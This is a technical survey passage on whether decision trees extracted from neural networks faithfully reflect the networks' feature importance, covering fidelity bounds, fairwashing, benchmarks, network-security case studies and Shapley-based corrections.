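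The method needs an error limit at every input. The surrogates in the fluid-flow test come with one, but an extracted tree doesn't. At some hybrid inputs the single-split tree is off by 1, the whole range of the network's output, so the limits would be useless.

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, needs only the average error. If S is any Sobol index of the network and Ŝ the same index of the surrogate, then

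$$|S - \hat{S}| \le \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - g(X))^2]}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

The bound applies to main effects, interactions and total indices. It is much tighter, at 1 − R², when the true index is 0 or 1 and, by symmetry, when the surrogate's index is 0 or 1.

| Fidelity (R²) | Largest possible error in any index | Largest possible error if either model ignores the feature |
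|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last column supports two firm conclusions about a network. If a tree has a fidelity of 0.95, the network must use any feature whose total index on the tree is above 0.05, and any feature the tree never splits on has a total index of at most 0.05 in the network. One measurement of fidelity is enough to draw these conclusions for every feature, whereas measuring the network directly takes separate runs for each feature.

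Rankings are harder to guarantee. Panin uses weighted sums of two independent terms to prove that the general bound can't be improved. For example, if a network computes 0.5z1 + 0.87z2, where z1 and z2 are independent and have a variance of 1, a surrogate that computes 0.75z1 + 0.43z2 has a fidelity of 0.75. The network's indices for z1 and z2 are 1/4 and 3/4, and the surrogate's are the reverse. By the same construction, indices of 0.4 and 0.6 can swap at a fidelity of 0.96.

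All of these results assume that the features are independent, so fidelity must be measured on inputs whose features are drawn independently. On such inputs, the single-split tree has a mean squared error of 0.375, twice the variance of the network's output, so its fidelity is −1. The bound on the error in an index is then 1.41, which is uninformative because that error can't exceed 1.

### Fidelity on the data and on hybrid inputs

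High fidelity on the data sometimes implies reasonable fidelity on hybrid inputs. Panin's analysis shows that if no kind of input is more than k times as common among the independently drawn inputs as in the data, the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most k. With k = 10, a fidelity of 0.99 on the data means at least 0.90 on the independent inputs, provided the variance of the network's output stays the same.

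When features are dependent, k is often infinite. In the running example, (1, 1, 0) makes up 1/16 of independent inputs but never occurs in the data. For two normally distributed features with any correlation, k is infinite because some combinations far from the center are arbitrarily rarer in the data than among independent inputs.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how quickly unusual inputs appear when random noise ignores the links between features. One test used the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in breast-cancer data, which have a correlation of 0.998. Independent noise of moderate size produced inputs that a detector flagged as unusual 66% of the time, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, with a correlation of 0.31, both kinds of noise produced about 7%. (The detector's threshold was set to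 flag about 10% of real cases.)

Noise that preserves correlations can still produce impossible inputs. In US census data, both kinds of noise gave about 73% of inputs impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, so symmetric noise makes at least one negative about three quarters of the time.

An importance measure that evaluates models only on real cases avoids this problem. Conditional Shapley values, for example, are identical for a tree and a network that agree on all the data. At (1, 1, 2), the single-split tree therefore has the same conditional scores as the network, including the misleading 1/12 for x3.

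Fidelity on the data guarantees agreement on exactly the measures that can't distinguish a feature the network uses from one that predicts the same outputs. Measures that can distinguish the two need hybrid inputs, so a study that uses them should also report fidelity on the hybrids. High fidelity there is more likely if the queries are drawn from a distribution similar to that of the hybrids, as the earlier section on queries showed.

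### Substitution by correlated features

The single-split tree replaces x1 and x2 with x3 because x3 carries the same information in the data. Real features are seldom perfect substitutes, but a partial substitute can be enough for a surrogate to match the network's predictions closely. When a surrogate leaves out a feature, its lowest possible mean squared error is the part of the network's output variance that the remaining features can't predict.

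Suppose a network's output is the sum of two independent, normally distributed features, P and Z, with equal variances. The network ignores a third feature, Q, which has a correlation of 0.9 with P. Q predicts 81% of the variance in P, so a surrogate that uses Q and Z fails to explain 9.5% of the variance in the network's output. Its fidelity is 0.905, although it doesn't use P, which accounts for half of that variance.

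Several features can also together substitute for another feature. For example, a tree could reconstruct a person's age from years of work experience, number of children and date of first loan, even if none of them closely matches age by itself. Checking correlations between pairs of features may therefore miss the problem.

### Hiding a protected feature

Substitution happens by accident in the examples so far, but someone could also use it deliberately to hide a network's reliance on a feature. Suppose x3 is a protected characteristic such as race, and a lender's network approves an applicant exactly when x3 is above 0.5. The two-split tree, which uses only x1 and x2, reproduces every decision about real applicants. The lender could present this tree as an explanation with 100% fidelity, and x3 would have zero importance.

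*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) automated this kind of deception to demonstrate the risk. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that imitate a model. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules, equivalent to a decision tree in which one branch of every split ends immediately. The search minimizes a weighted sum of the list's disagreement with the model, its length, and its unfairness. The paper defines unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favorable prediction.

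"Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization" describes tests of LaundryML on random forests trained to predict high incomes from census data and reoffending from criminal records. From the rule lists that LaundryML found for each forest, the researchers kept those with at most half the forest's unfairness, then chose the one whose predictions matched the forest's most often.

| | Income | Reoffending |
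|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the forest | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of the sensitive feature, forest | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of the sensitive feature, rule list | last | 13th |

The sensitive feature was gender for income and race for reoffending. The income result is more worrying, because the reoffending rule list's predictions differ from the forest's for a quarter of the people. But the income rule list's 90.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks, since about three quarters of the people in the census data have incomes below the threshold, and a rule that always predicts a low income would probably match most of the forest's predictions too. In further tests on the income data, LaundryML also found fairer-looking rule lists for a neural network.

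Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. For each woman whom the income model had rejected and whose neighborhood in the data showed some unfairness, the algorithm searched for a rule list that also rejected her. With the strongest penalty on unfairness, it always found one that treated men and women in her neighborhood equally.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about which features a model uses. They also give a condition for when a misleading explanation exists. Let L be the disagreement between the model and its best explanation, ε_R the disagreement between the model and the best version of it without the prohibited features, and ε_A the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the explanation of that version. If users accept explanations with a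 disagreement of up to ε_+, a misleading one exists whenever

$$L + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A \le \varepsilon_+$$

For instance, if the three quantities are 2%, 3% and 1%, the left-hand side is 9%. Users who accept a 10% disagreement could then be misled.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how misleading explanations affect trust among people with expertise in law and criminal justice. They built a bail-decision model that used race and gender. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to participants directly and ask whether they trusted it. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw a misleading explanation that left out race and gender and included features such as previous failures to appear in court.

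This deception depends on the auditor seeing only the surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues ranked features with FairML, a tool that only needs to query a model, and gender ranked second when they applied it to the forest itself. In the lender example, shuffling x3 would change 37.5% of the network's decisions but none of the two-split tree's, so an auditor who could run the network would see at once that the explanation was wrong.

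### Evidence from larger models

Three studies from 2026 show that agreement in predictions does not always carry over to feature importance, although none of them extracts a single decision tree from a network.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested whether one language model can stand in for another. They compared eleven models from four families, including some that outsiders can use only through an interface. In the main test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds, which measure how strongly a model prefers "yes" to "no". They then removed one sentence of the passage at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed.

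Agreement between two models is measured here by the squared correlation. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. When single words were removed, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168. Randomness in the models' outputs explains little of this disagreement, because repeated sampling gave a ceiling on agreement of at least 0.913. Across seven test settings, agreement on answers was higher than agreement on effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

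Part of the difference comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. Suppose two models have log-odds near 5 when the answer is "yes" and near −5 when it is "no", plus unrelated fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1. The squared correlation between their log-odds is 0.92. Subtracting the log-odds without a sentence from the log-odds with it cancels the shared 5 or −5, so only the unrelated fluctuations may remain.

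Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by splitting the questions by correct answer. For "yes" questions, the median agreement was 0.498 on answers and 0.428 on effects. For "no" questions the gap disappeared, with medians of 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on effects was more than twice as high as agreement on answers. The overall result therefore shows that a high pooled correlation can mostly reflect two models getting the same questions right, not that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

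The same could be true of an extracted tree. If the tree and the network both separate the classes well, the tree will have high fidelity even if their scores within each class are unrelated. Measuring the tree's fidelity to the network's scores within each class would reveal this.

The language models in the study were trained separately, whereas an extracted tree is trained to imitate its network, so the study's figures don't predict how well trees will do. Some stand-ins were useful for part of the data. The researchers used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple measure of word overlap. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

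Burger's experiments are closer to tree extraction because Burger fitted the surrogates to the model's outputs, but each surrogate was a linear or logistic model of the area around one input. In one experiment, Burger trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and fitted logistic surrogates around 50 inputs on its decision boundary. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighborhood but 0.1094 close to the input being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall error.

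Another experiment used a random forest trained on six features from census data. Burger fitted several linear surrogates around each of 250 people, using either real combinations of feature values or combinations with some features shuffled. The surrogates had almost the same error on nearby real cases, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient for 16% to 20% of the people. Chance accounts for part of this, because drawing a new sample of real combinations changed the top feature for 8% of them. The rest is the same problem as with the two example trees, on a smaller scale.

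*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) uses random forests as surrogates for DeBERTa models, large networks that predict an essay's score from its text. The study covered three writing prompts, each with about 12,700 student responses and separate scores for Expression and Conventions. The forests learned to predict the network's score from 61 hand-made features of each response, such as average sentence length. On held-out responses, their fidelity ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

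Interventional Shapley values on the forests ranked "cohesion strength" first in all six cases. This feature combines vocabulary overlap between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences. If the network scored longer responses higher, the feature could rank high for that reason alone.

For the Conventions score, features that Hemenway and Wolfe matched to the scoring guide accounted for only 12% to 18% of the importance among the top 15 features. They list three possible explanations: the features measured grammar poorly, the matching was incomplete, or the network gave higher scores for general qualities such as cohesion. We can't tell from the surrogates alone which is right.

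None of the bounds applies here, because the network's input is text, not the 61 features. There may be no essay that combines one response's cohesion with another's sentence length, particularly as some features are calculated from others. The forests can be run on such combinations but the network can't, so there is no network score to compare with theirs. Testing the claim about cohesion would require editing essays to change their cohesion while keeping other qualities as constant as possible, then scoring them again. Hemenway and Wolfe say that their importance scores describe the forests and that the features may not match anything inside the network.

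### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

These difficulties raise the question of whether to explain a network with a simpler model at all. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models from the start when a decision has serious consequences, because explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm.

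The bounds strengthen this objection. A tree's importance scores may be wrong unless it agrees with the network on every input that matters, and if it does, an organization could replace the network with the tree. Some results from earlier sections also favor using the simpler model. TREPAN's tree for heart disease was almost as accurate as its network. In Eshbaugh's house-price test, the linear surrogate predicted actual prices in the highest-income tenth better than the network did, although neither had been trained on homes from that range.

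Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a more general reason. Many tasks have several almost equally accurate models (the Rashomon effect), so it is often possible to pick an interpretable one with little loss of accuracy.

One reply to Rudin's advice to use interpretable models is that they are sometimes much less accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that complex models typically perform better and are therefore preferable in many situations. The evidence is mixed. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, the network predicted costs clearly better than an ordinary linear model did. For essay scoring, Hemenway and Wolfe note that the advantage of transformers over older feature-based systems varies between tasks. Whether Rudin's advice is right therefore depends on the data set, and the only way to find out is to train a good interpretable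 model and compare it with the complex one.

A stronger reply is that some people who need explanations don't choose the model. A regulator or a rejected applicant needs to know what the lender's current network does, even if the lender could have used a better model. But this reply supports examining the network more than it supports using surrogates. Auditors have no protection against fairwashing unless they can query the network, and if they can query it, they can shuffle its inputs directly.

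Surrogates are also useful for limited claims, such as the two that Panin's bound supports. An approximation is enough for these if its error on independent inputs is known.

Hemenway and Wolfe say researchers should establish that a surrogate has high fidelity before they interpret its importance scores. This would rule out many poor explanations, including three of the four approaches in their own study, whose fidelity was as low as 0.26 to 0.43 for some scores. But a fidelity check on held-out data can't detect substitution, since the single-split tree would pass it with a fidelity of 1.

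## Tests against known or directly verified importance

Checking whether an extracted tree identifies the right features requires evidence about the network that doesn't come from the tree. Researchers can train a network on synthetic data in which they chose the features that determine the outcome, or set a network's weights by hand so that they know exactly what it computes. They can also change the features that an importance method ranks highly and see how the network's output changes.

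### Planted features

To plant features, a researcher makes up a rule that determines the outcome from certain features, adds irrelevant features and trains a network on the resulting data. A good importance method should then rank the features in the rule first. But the researcher doesn't know what rule the network learned, so if an irrelevant feature ranks first, either the method is wrong or the network relies on that feature. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network is not guaranteed to use the planted features.

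In the running example, the planted rule is "x1 or x2". Another network could learn to use only x3 and make no mistakes on the data. A correct method would assign all the importance to x3, but the benchmark would count this as a failure.

An image test in *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in trained networks. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the shape. When all combinations of shape and background were equally common, 94% of DeepLIFT's attribution for a convolutional network fell on the shape. When some shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, the share fell to 52%. They attribute the drop to the second network having learned to use the background, in which case the lower figure correctly reflects what that network does.

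*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023), the best-known quantitative benchmark of this kind, has the same difficulty. It compares 20 methods on five synthetic classification tasks. In RING, the label is positive if two features place a point on a ring. In XOR, it is positive if exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Two more tasks combine these rules and have four and six relevant features. In the last, DAG, seven features cause the outcome and many others only correlate with it.

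In every task except DAG, they added irrelevant features until there were 2,048 features in total and kept the number of examples at 1,000. If a task has p relevant features, a method's score is the percentage of them that it ranks among its top p. The table gives scores averaged over all the feature counts.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, network | 24.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 14.3 |
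| Permutation importance, network | 25.8 | 53.0 | 32.9 | 55.6 | 16.7 |
| Sampled Shapley values, network | 23.5 | 52.3 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 16.7 |
| Impurity importance, random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| TreeSHAP, random forest | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |

The trees did much better on most tasks, but none were extracted from a network. The forests learned from the true labels, and TreeSHAP measured feature importance in those forests. The results show that forests were better at finding predictive features in these data, but they are no evidence that a tree extracted from a network reproduces the network's ranking of features.

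The networks' low scores probably have more to do with training than with the importance methods. On RING, the networks did little better than guessing once there were more than 32 features, so they had not learned the ring that the methods were meant to detect. A random ranking would average about 18% on this task, not far below the 24% to 26% in the table. The benchmark also included seven other attribution methods for the same kind of network, among them the plain gradient and DeepLIFT. On each task, all ten methods scored within five percentage points of one another, although they measure quite different things. Passemiers and colleagues warn that if a network relies on irrelevant features, a method that explains it will rank those features highly.

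On XOR, the forests had no clear advantage. Splitting on one of the relevant features leaves the classes evenly mixed, so an algorithm that chooses one split at a time cannot distinguish that feature from an irrelevant one. Extraction with single-feature splits would have the same problem with a network that had learned XOR, however many queries it used.

In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Fluri tested what happens when features become more correlated. The outcome was a weighted sum of 20 features plus noise, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, with whole-number weights between −10 and 10. In some settings, Fluri added ten spurious features that correlated with the others but had a weight of zero. Each experiment used 1,000 examples and a network with three small hidden layers, and Fluri repeated it 100 times. Fluri rated each method by the share of the variance in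 the true weights that its importance scores explained.

| | Weak correlation | Strong correlation | Weak, spurious features | Strong, spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.142 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.137 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| LIME | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| Network's R² on new data | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.437 | 0.533 |

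Without spurious features, stronger correlation reduced the scores of DeepLIFT, sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients by 26% to 35%, while the networks' predictions improved from an R² of 0.50 to 0.61. When features are correlated, a network can predict well with weights that are far from the true ones, and a method that describes such a network correctly will get a lower score. The experiment can't separate this effect from errors in the methods, so it doesn't establish Fluri's conclusion that the methods struggle with correlated data.

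Even the best scores are low, partly because the networks fell well short of the achievable R² of about 0.86. Fluri also summed each feature's positive and negative contributions over all the rows, using the feature's average value as the baseline, which may have lowered the scores further. In a linear model, these contributions would cancel almost completely, however large the feature's weight. Fluri's rule isn't linear in the features the network received, so some of the signal would remain.

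The study is relevant only to the network side of the comparison, because Fluri did not extract a tree from a network or train one on the data.

### Networks with known weights

Setting a network's weights by hand removes the uncertainty about what it learned. The running example uses such a network. Lee and colleagues built similar networks for simple rules, such as weighted sums, interactions, "and" and "or", and trained ordinary networks on the same data.

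For the "or" rule, integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly on the hand-built network. On the trained networks, the scores had a mean squared error of 0.034, although the predictions had an error of only 0.002. Two networks can give the same outputs on the data and still differ between the data points, as f and g did earlier. The trained networks may therefore have computed "or" in another way, in which case the expected scores did not apply to them.

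Hand-built networks are also useful for finding software faults. In one of them, some inputs could not affect the predicted probabilities, so their scores should have been near zero. The Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalization step that the library applied at the wrong point. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

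Even when a network's weights are known, the expected scores depend on how importance is defined. Lee and colleagues derived their expected scores by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so a method that uses another definition can score badly without being wrong. Hand-built networks may also behave differently from trained ones. When one feature cancelled another, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on trained ones, perhaps because training spread the cancellation over many hidden units.

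Any measure of a network's own behavior should give a feature with a weight of zero a score of zero, however importance is defined. Lee and colleagues did not test extracted trees, but the same networks would work for such a test. A researcher could add a zero-weight feature that correlates with one the network uses, extract trees, and measure that feature's importance in the trees.

Khakzar and colleagues developed an alternative that works with an ordinary trained network. They start with an image of random noise and adjust two small patches of pixels. The first patch raises the network's score for class A, while the second raises the score for class B and leaves the score for class A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. An importance method that explains the score for class A should therefore give the second patch no credit. This test verifies only what the network does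 with one constructed image, so it doesn't show which features the network uses across a data set.

### Deleting features and retraining

A deletion test works on any network and on real data. The researcher removes features in order of importance and records how much the network's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change faster than if the features were removed in random order.

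In the running example, the single-split tree ranks x3 first. Setting x3 to 0 changes none of the network's outputs on the four data rows. Setting either x1 or x2 alone to 0 changes one output in four, so setting a randomly chosen feature to 0 would change one in six on average. The tree's ranking therefore does worse than chance. Setting both x1 and x2 to 0 changes three outputs in four.

Deleting features usually creates hybrid inputs, so part of the change may come from the network behaving erratically on unfamiliar data. The remove-and-retrain test avoids this by also removing the features from the training data, training a new network and measuring the loss of accuracy. But retraining only shows whether the data contain substitutes for a feature, not whether the original network used the feature or its substitutes.

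### Recent benchmarks with trees

The recent benchmark closest to a test of extraction uses random forests instead of networks. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods of summarizing a forest on 11 simulated tasks and 67 other data sets. Several of these methods fit a tree to the forest's predictions, as extraction fits one to a network's. They separately measured how well each summary matched the forest's predictions and how well it matched the forest's choice of variables.

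How well a method matched the forest's variables often differed from how well it matched the forest's predictions. In two of the simulations, the method that picks the most typical tree from the forest matched the variables best and the predictions worst. On tasks with linear effects, linear models matched the predictions well but the variables poorly. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

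Their result supports the argument about substitution, but the size of the gap may be different in networks. Each split in their forests was limited to a random selection of the variables, which forces a forest to use variables that a single tree would leave out. In addition, the measure of variable use counts splits, which networks don't have.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of trees and forests trained directly on data, with no network involved. Their benchmark shows that the importances defined as true for a task can be wrong for a model trained on it. In one task, only the feature X1 determines the label, and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1. The benchmark sets the true importance at 1 for X1 and 0.9 for X2, because X2 is indirectly related to the label. But in the decision tree trained on these data,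 X1 had all the impurity importance and X2 had none, so an accurate explanation of the tree would be wrong by the benchmark's standard.

The RENTT experiments by Monke and colleagues compared a network with a tree, but the tree was an exact conversion of the network, so they don't test extraction by imitation either.

### Trustee and network security

The most informative tests of extracted trees come from computer security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to find out whether models that detect attacks had learned shortcuts, meaning patterns that work on a particular data set but have nothing to do with the real task. Trustee extracts a tree as follows:

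1. Label the training data with the model's own predictions.
2. Draw a random sample of these data, fit a tree to part of it and test the tree on the rest.
3. Add the inputs that the tree got wrong back to the pool, so that later samples contain more of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the few branches that classify the most inputs.
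6. Repeat everything, typically ten times, and return the tree whose predictions agree best with those of the others.

The last step reduces the instability described earlier, though it compares the trees' predictions rather than their features. Trustee uses only real data and generates no queries, so it has no hybrid inputs that could distinguish a feature the model uses from a substitute. Jacobs and colleagues therefore treat what the tree shows as suspicions that an expert has to test on the model.

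One case study applied Trustee to a published neural network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers reported almost perfect accuracy. The extracted tree had only three tests, one each on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and it reproduced all the network's decisions on the test data.

Jacobs and colleagues then checked what these bytes contained. The non-VPN recordings all included an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so from byte 40 onward the same position held different information in the two classes. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was a code for the transmission protocol, with a value of 6 or 17. In non-VPN samples, it was part of a machine's hardware address, and its value was usually above 17. The tree was therefore separating the classes by a difference unrelated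 to VPNs.

To test whether the network used the same shortcut, the researchers changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the network followed the tree's rules, it should have misclassified all of these samples. The researchers then altered larger blocks of bytes.

| Altered bytes | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
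| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had perfect fidelity to the network on the data and assigned all importance to three bytes. Changing all three at once made no difference to the network's accuracy, so the tree's importance scores were wrong about the network.

The tree was still useful for understanding the data. It showed that a few bytes near the start of each recording were enough to reproduce the network's answers, which led Jacobs and colleagues to inspect the files and find the missing headers. The evidence about the network came from altering whole blocks, which showed that the network relied heavily on the first 128 bytes and could use some of them in place of others.

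Altering random blocks can also disrupt a network by producing strange inputs. The published test has no comparison with altering 128 bytes elsewhere in the recording, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the strangeness of the inputs. Bytes 64 to 127 may also include some of the actual traffic as well as headers. The result for bytes 32 to 63 is easier to interpret because headers fill that block. A researcher could have found this block without a tree by altering each 32-byte block in turn, which takes 25 runs per sample.

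**Anomaly detection.** The hypothesis drawn from the tree was better supported for Kitsune, a group of small neural networks that gives network traffic an anomaly score based on 115 statistics. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with three branches and a fidelity of 0.94. The tree used two measures of the number of recent packets, which suggested that Kitsune detected attacks mainly by their volume.

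They tested this by spacing out some of the attack packets while keeping their order. As the volume fell, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of normal traffic. This confirms that Kitsune depends on volume, but not that it depends on the two statistics in the tree, because changing the timing also affects many other statistics. Some normal traffic also received unusually high scores after the change.

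**Heartbleed attacks.** Another case study used a random forest that detects several kinds of attack. The extracted tree identified the Heartbleed attack, which makes a server leak data from its memory, by the large size of the server's replies. After removing this feature, Jacobs and colleagues found that the total time between replies identified the attack almost as well, because the attacker in the training data had always kept the connection open.

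They then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection but kept the replies about the same size. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 score for this attack fell from 1 to 0. The tree's main rule would presumably have caught them all, because the replies were still large. Here too, the tree helped to find a weakness but incorrectly predicted the model's behavior on new inputs.

One model reads 4,480 features, most of them individual bits of packet headers. Its extracted tree identified the time-to-live field, which limits how far a packet can travel, as important. The field's value differed between attacks and normal traffic because the attacks came from outside the network. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed prominent features, including this field, and retrained the model until only bits from one optional field were left. The final model still had an F1 score of 0.990.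 The data therefore contained many shortcuts, but retraining can't show which ones the original model used.

They also ran the original model on real traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 score was 0.282. It detected only 14% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections. The tree had indicated that the model identified port scans by the absence of a second packet, and most scans on the campus had one, which may explain the low detection rate. But the model also missed every denial-of-service attack, so its failure on port scans only modestly supports this explanation.

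A follow-up study, *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), used Trustee on four models and found that the top parts of the extracted trees were identical. The trees exposed a shortcut based on time-to-live and, after new data removed it, another shortcut. But identical trees don't prove that all four models used the same features. If the models make the same predictions on the data, an algorithm that uses only those data can extract the same tree from each, just as any network that computes "x1 or x2" on the four rows would yield the split on x3. Collecting new data without the shortcut is a sound response either way, because it prevents future models from learning it.

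*Patch Shortcuts* (2021) takes the same approach with an interpretable network instead of a tree. It uses the network to find suspicious image patches, then tests those patches on the original model.

### A test for an extracted tree

These studies suggest a way to measure how well an extracted tree's importance scores describe its network. This method uses permutation importance without labels, but interventional Shapley values with a fixed background would also work.

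1. Train one network and add a decoy, which is an extra input that correlates strongly with an existing feature. Give the decoy a weight of zero, so that the network's outputs don't change.
2. Set aside 1,000 rows that neither the network nor the extraction algorithm has used. Shuffle each feature ten times and save the shuffled rows.
3. Run the network on the original and shuffled rows and compute its importance scores. With 20 features, including the decoy, this takes 201,000 runs. Repeat with new shuffles to see how well the network's ranking agrees with itself.
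4. Extract 50 trees with the same settings but different random queries. Compute each tree's scores on exactly the same rows as the network's.
5. Report each tree's fidelity on the original rows and, separately for each feature, on the shuffled rows.
6. Compute the rank correlation between each tree's scores and the network's. Report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the trees, along with the decoy's score.

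In the running example, x3 is already a decoy. The results for the two trees would be:

| | Single-split tree | Two-split tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the data rows | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity with x1 shuffled | 75% | 100% |
| Fidelity with x2 shuffled | 75% | 100% |
| Fidelity with x3 shuffled | 62.5% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with the network | −1 | 1 |
| Score of the decoy x3 | 0.375 | 0 |

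If half of the extractions produced the first tree and half the second, the average rank correlation would be 0, which matches neither tree's correlation. The spread of the correlations would show that the result depends on which tree a user gets. When many features have scores close to zero, their order is mostly noise, so a study should also report the differences between the scores.

The agreement with the network from step 3 is a practical upper limit. If two sets of shuffles on the same network have a rank correlation of 0.9, a tree with a correlation of 0.88 is doing about as well as the test can detect.

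Two further comparisons would show whether an extracted tree describes this network in particular. One uses trees trained directly on the true labels, with the same size limit. The other uses a second network, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. If the extracted trees match the second network's importance scores as closely as they match their own network's, they may reflect only what the two networks have in common.

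## Fitting trees to masked runs of the network and correcting the error

The test at the end of the last section measures how far a tree's importance scores are from the network's. Several recent methods use the same kind of comparison to correct the tree's scores. To explain one prediction, they take four steps:

1. Leave a random subset of the features unchanged, mask the others (for example by setting them to zero), and run the network.
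2. Repeat this for many subsets and fit trees to the outputs. The trees' only inputs are whether each feature is masked or not.
3. Compute Shapley values exactly on the trees.
4. Estimate the remaining error from the gaps between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions, and add it to the trees' scores.

Nobody has to read these trees, so most of the methods use boosting and fit a hundred or more.

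### Correcting a poor tree

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the outputs v(S) for different coalitions S, and the weights don't depend on v. If v is the sum of two functions, its Shapley values are therefore the sums of theirs. Let g(S) be the tree's prediction when only the features in S are unmasked. Since v = g + (v − g),

$$\phi_j(v) = \phi_j(g) + \phi_j(v - g)$$

The last term is the Shapley value of the residual, which is the network's output minus the tree's. The equation holds for any g, even one that fits the network badly.

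In the running example, take the input (1, 1, 2) and set masked features to 0. The network then outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is unmasked, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tree has a single split, on whether x1 is masked, and predicts the average output in each branch.

| Unmasked features | Network | Tree | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
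| x2 and x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1, with or without others | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unmasking x1 always raises the tree's prediction by 0.5, so the tree's Shapley values are (0.5, 0, 0).

For the residual, unmasking x2 adds 1 if x1 is still masked and nothing otherwise. Since x1 is still masked in half of all orders, x2 gets 0.5. Unmasking x1 adds 0.5 if x2 is still masked and subtracts 0.5 if it isn't, which averages to 0. Unmasking x3 never changes the residual. The correction is therefore (0, 0.5, 0), and the total is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which matches the network's Shapley values.

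A different tree would need a different correction. If the tree predicted 1/3 instead of 1/2 when x1 is masked, its Shapley values would be (2/3, 0, 0) and the correction would be (−1/6, 1/2, 0), which still add up to (1/2, 1/2, 0). An exact correction therefore removes errors from the final scores that come from an arbitrary order of splits or from a split that worked only by chance.

An exact correction requires running the network on all eight coalitions, and those runs are enough to compute the Shapley values without a tree. With more features, researchers have to estimate the correction from a sample of coalitions. A tree that fits the network closely leaves small residuals, which add less noise to the estimate.

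### Why masked runs expose an unused feature

A tree-building algorithm that sees only the four data rows splits on x3. Masked runs prevent this in the same way as the independent queries described earlier. If a separate coin toss decides whether to mask each feature, the masks are independent, and a split on x3 removes none of the variance in the output. The algorithm instead grows a tree that tests x1 and x2, in either order.

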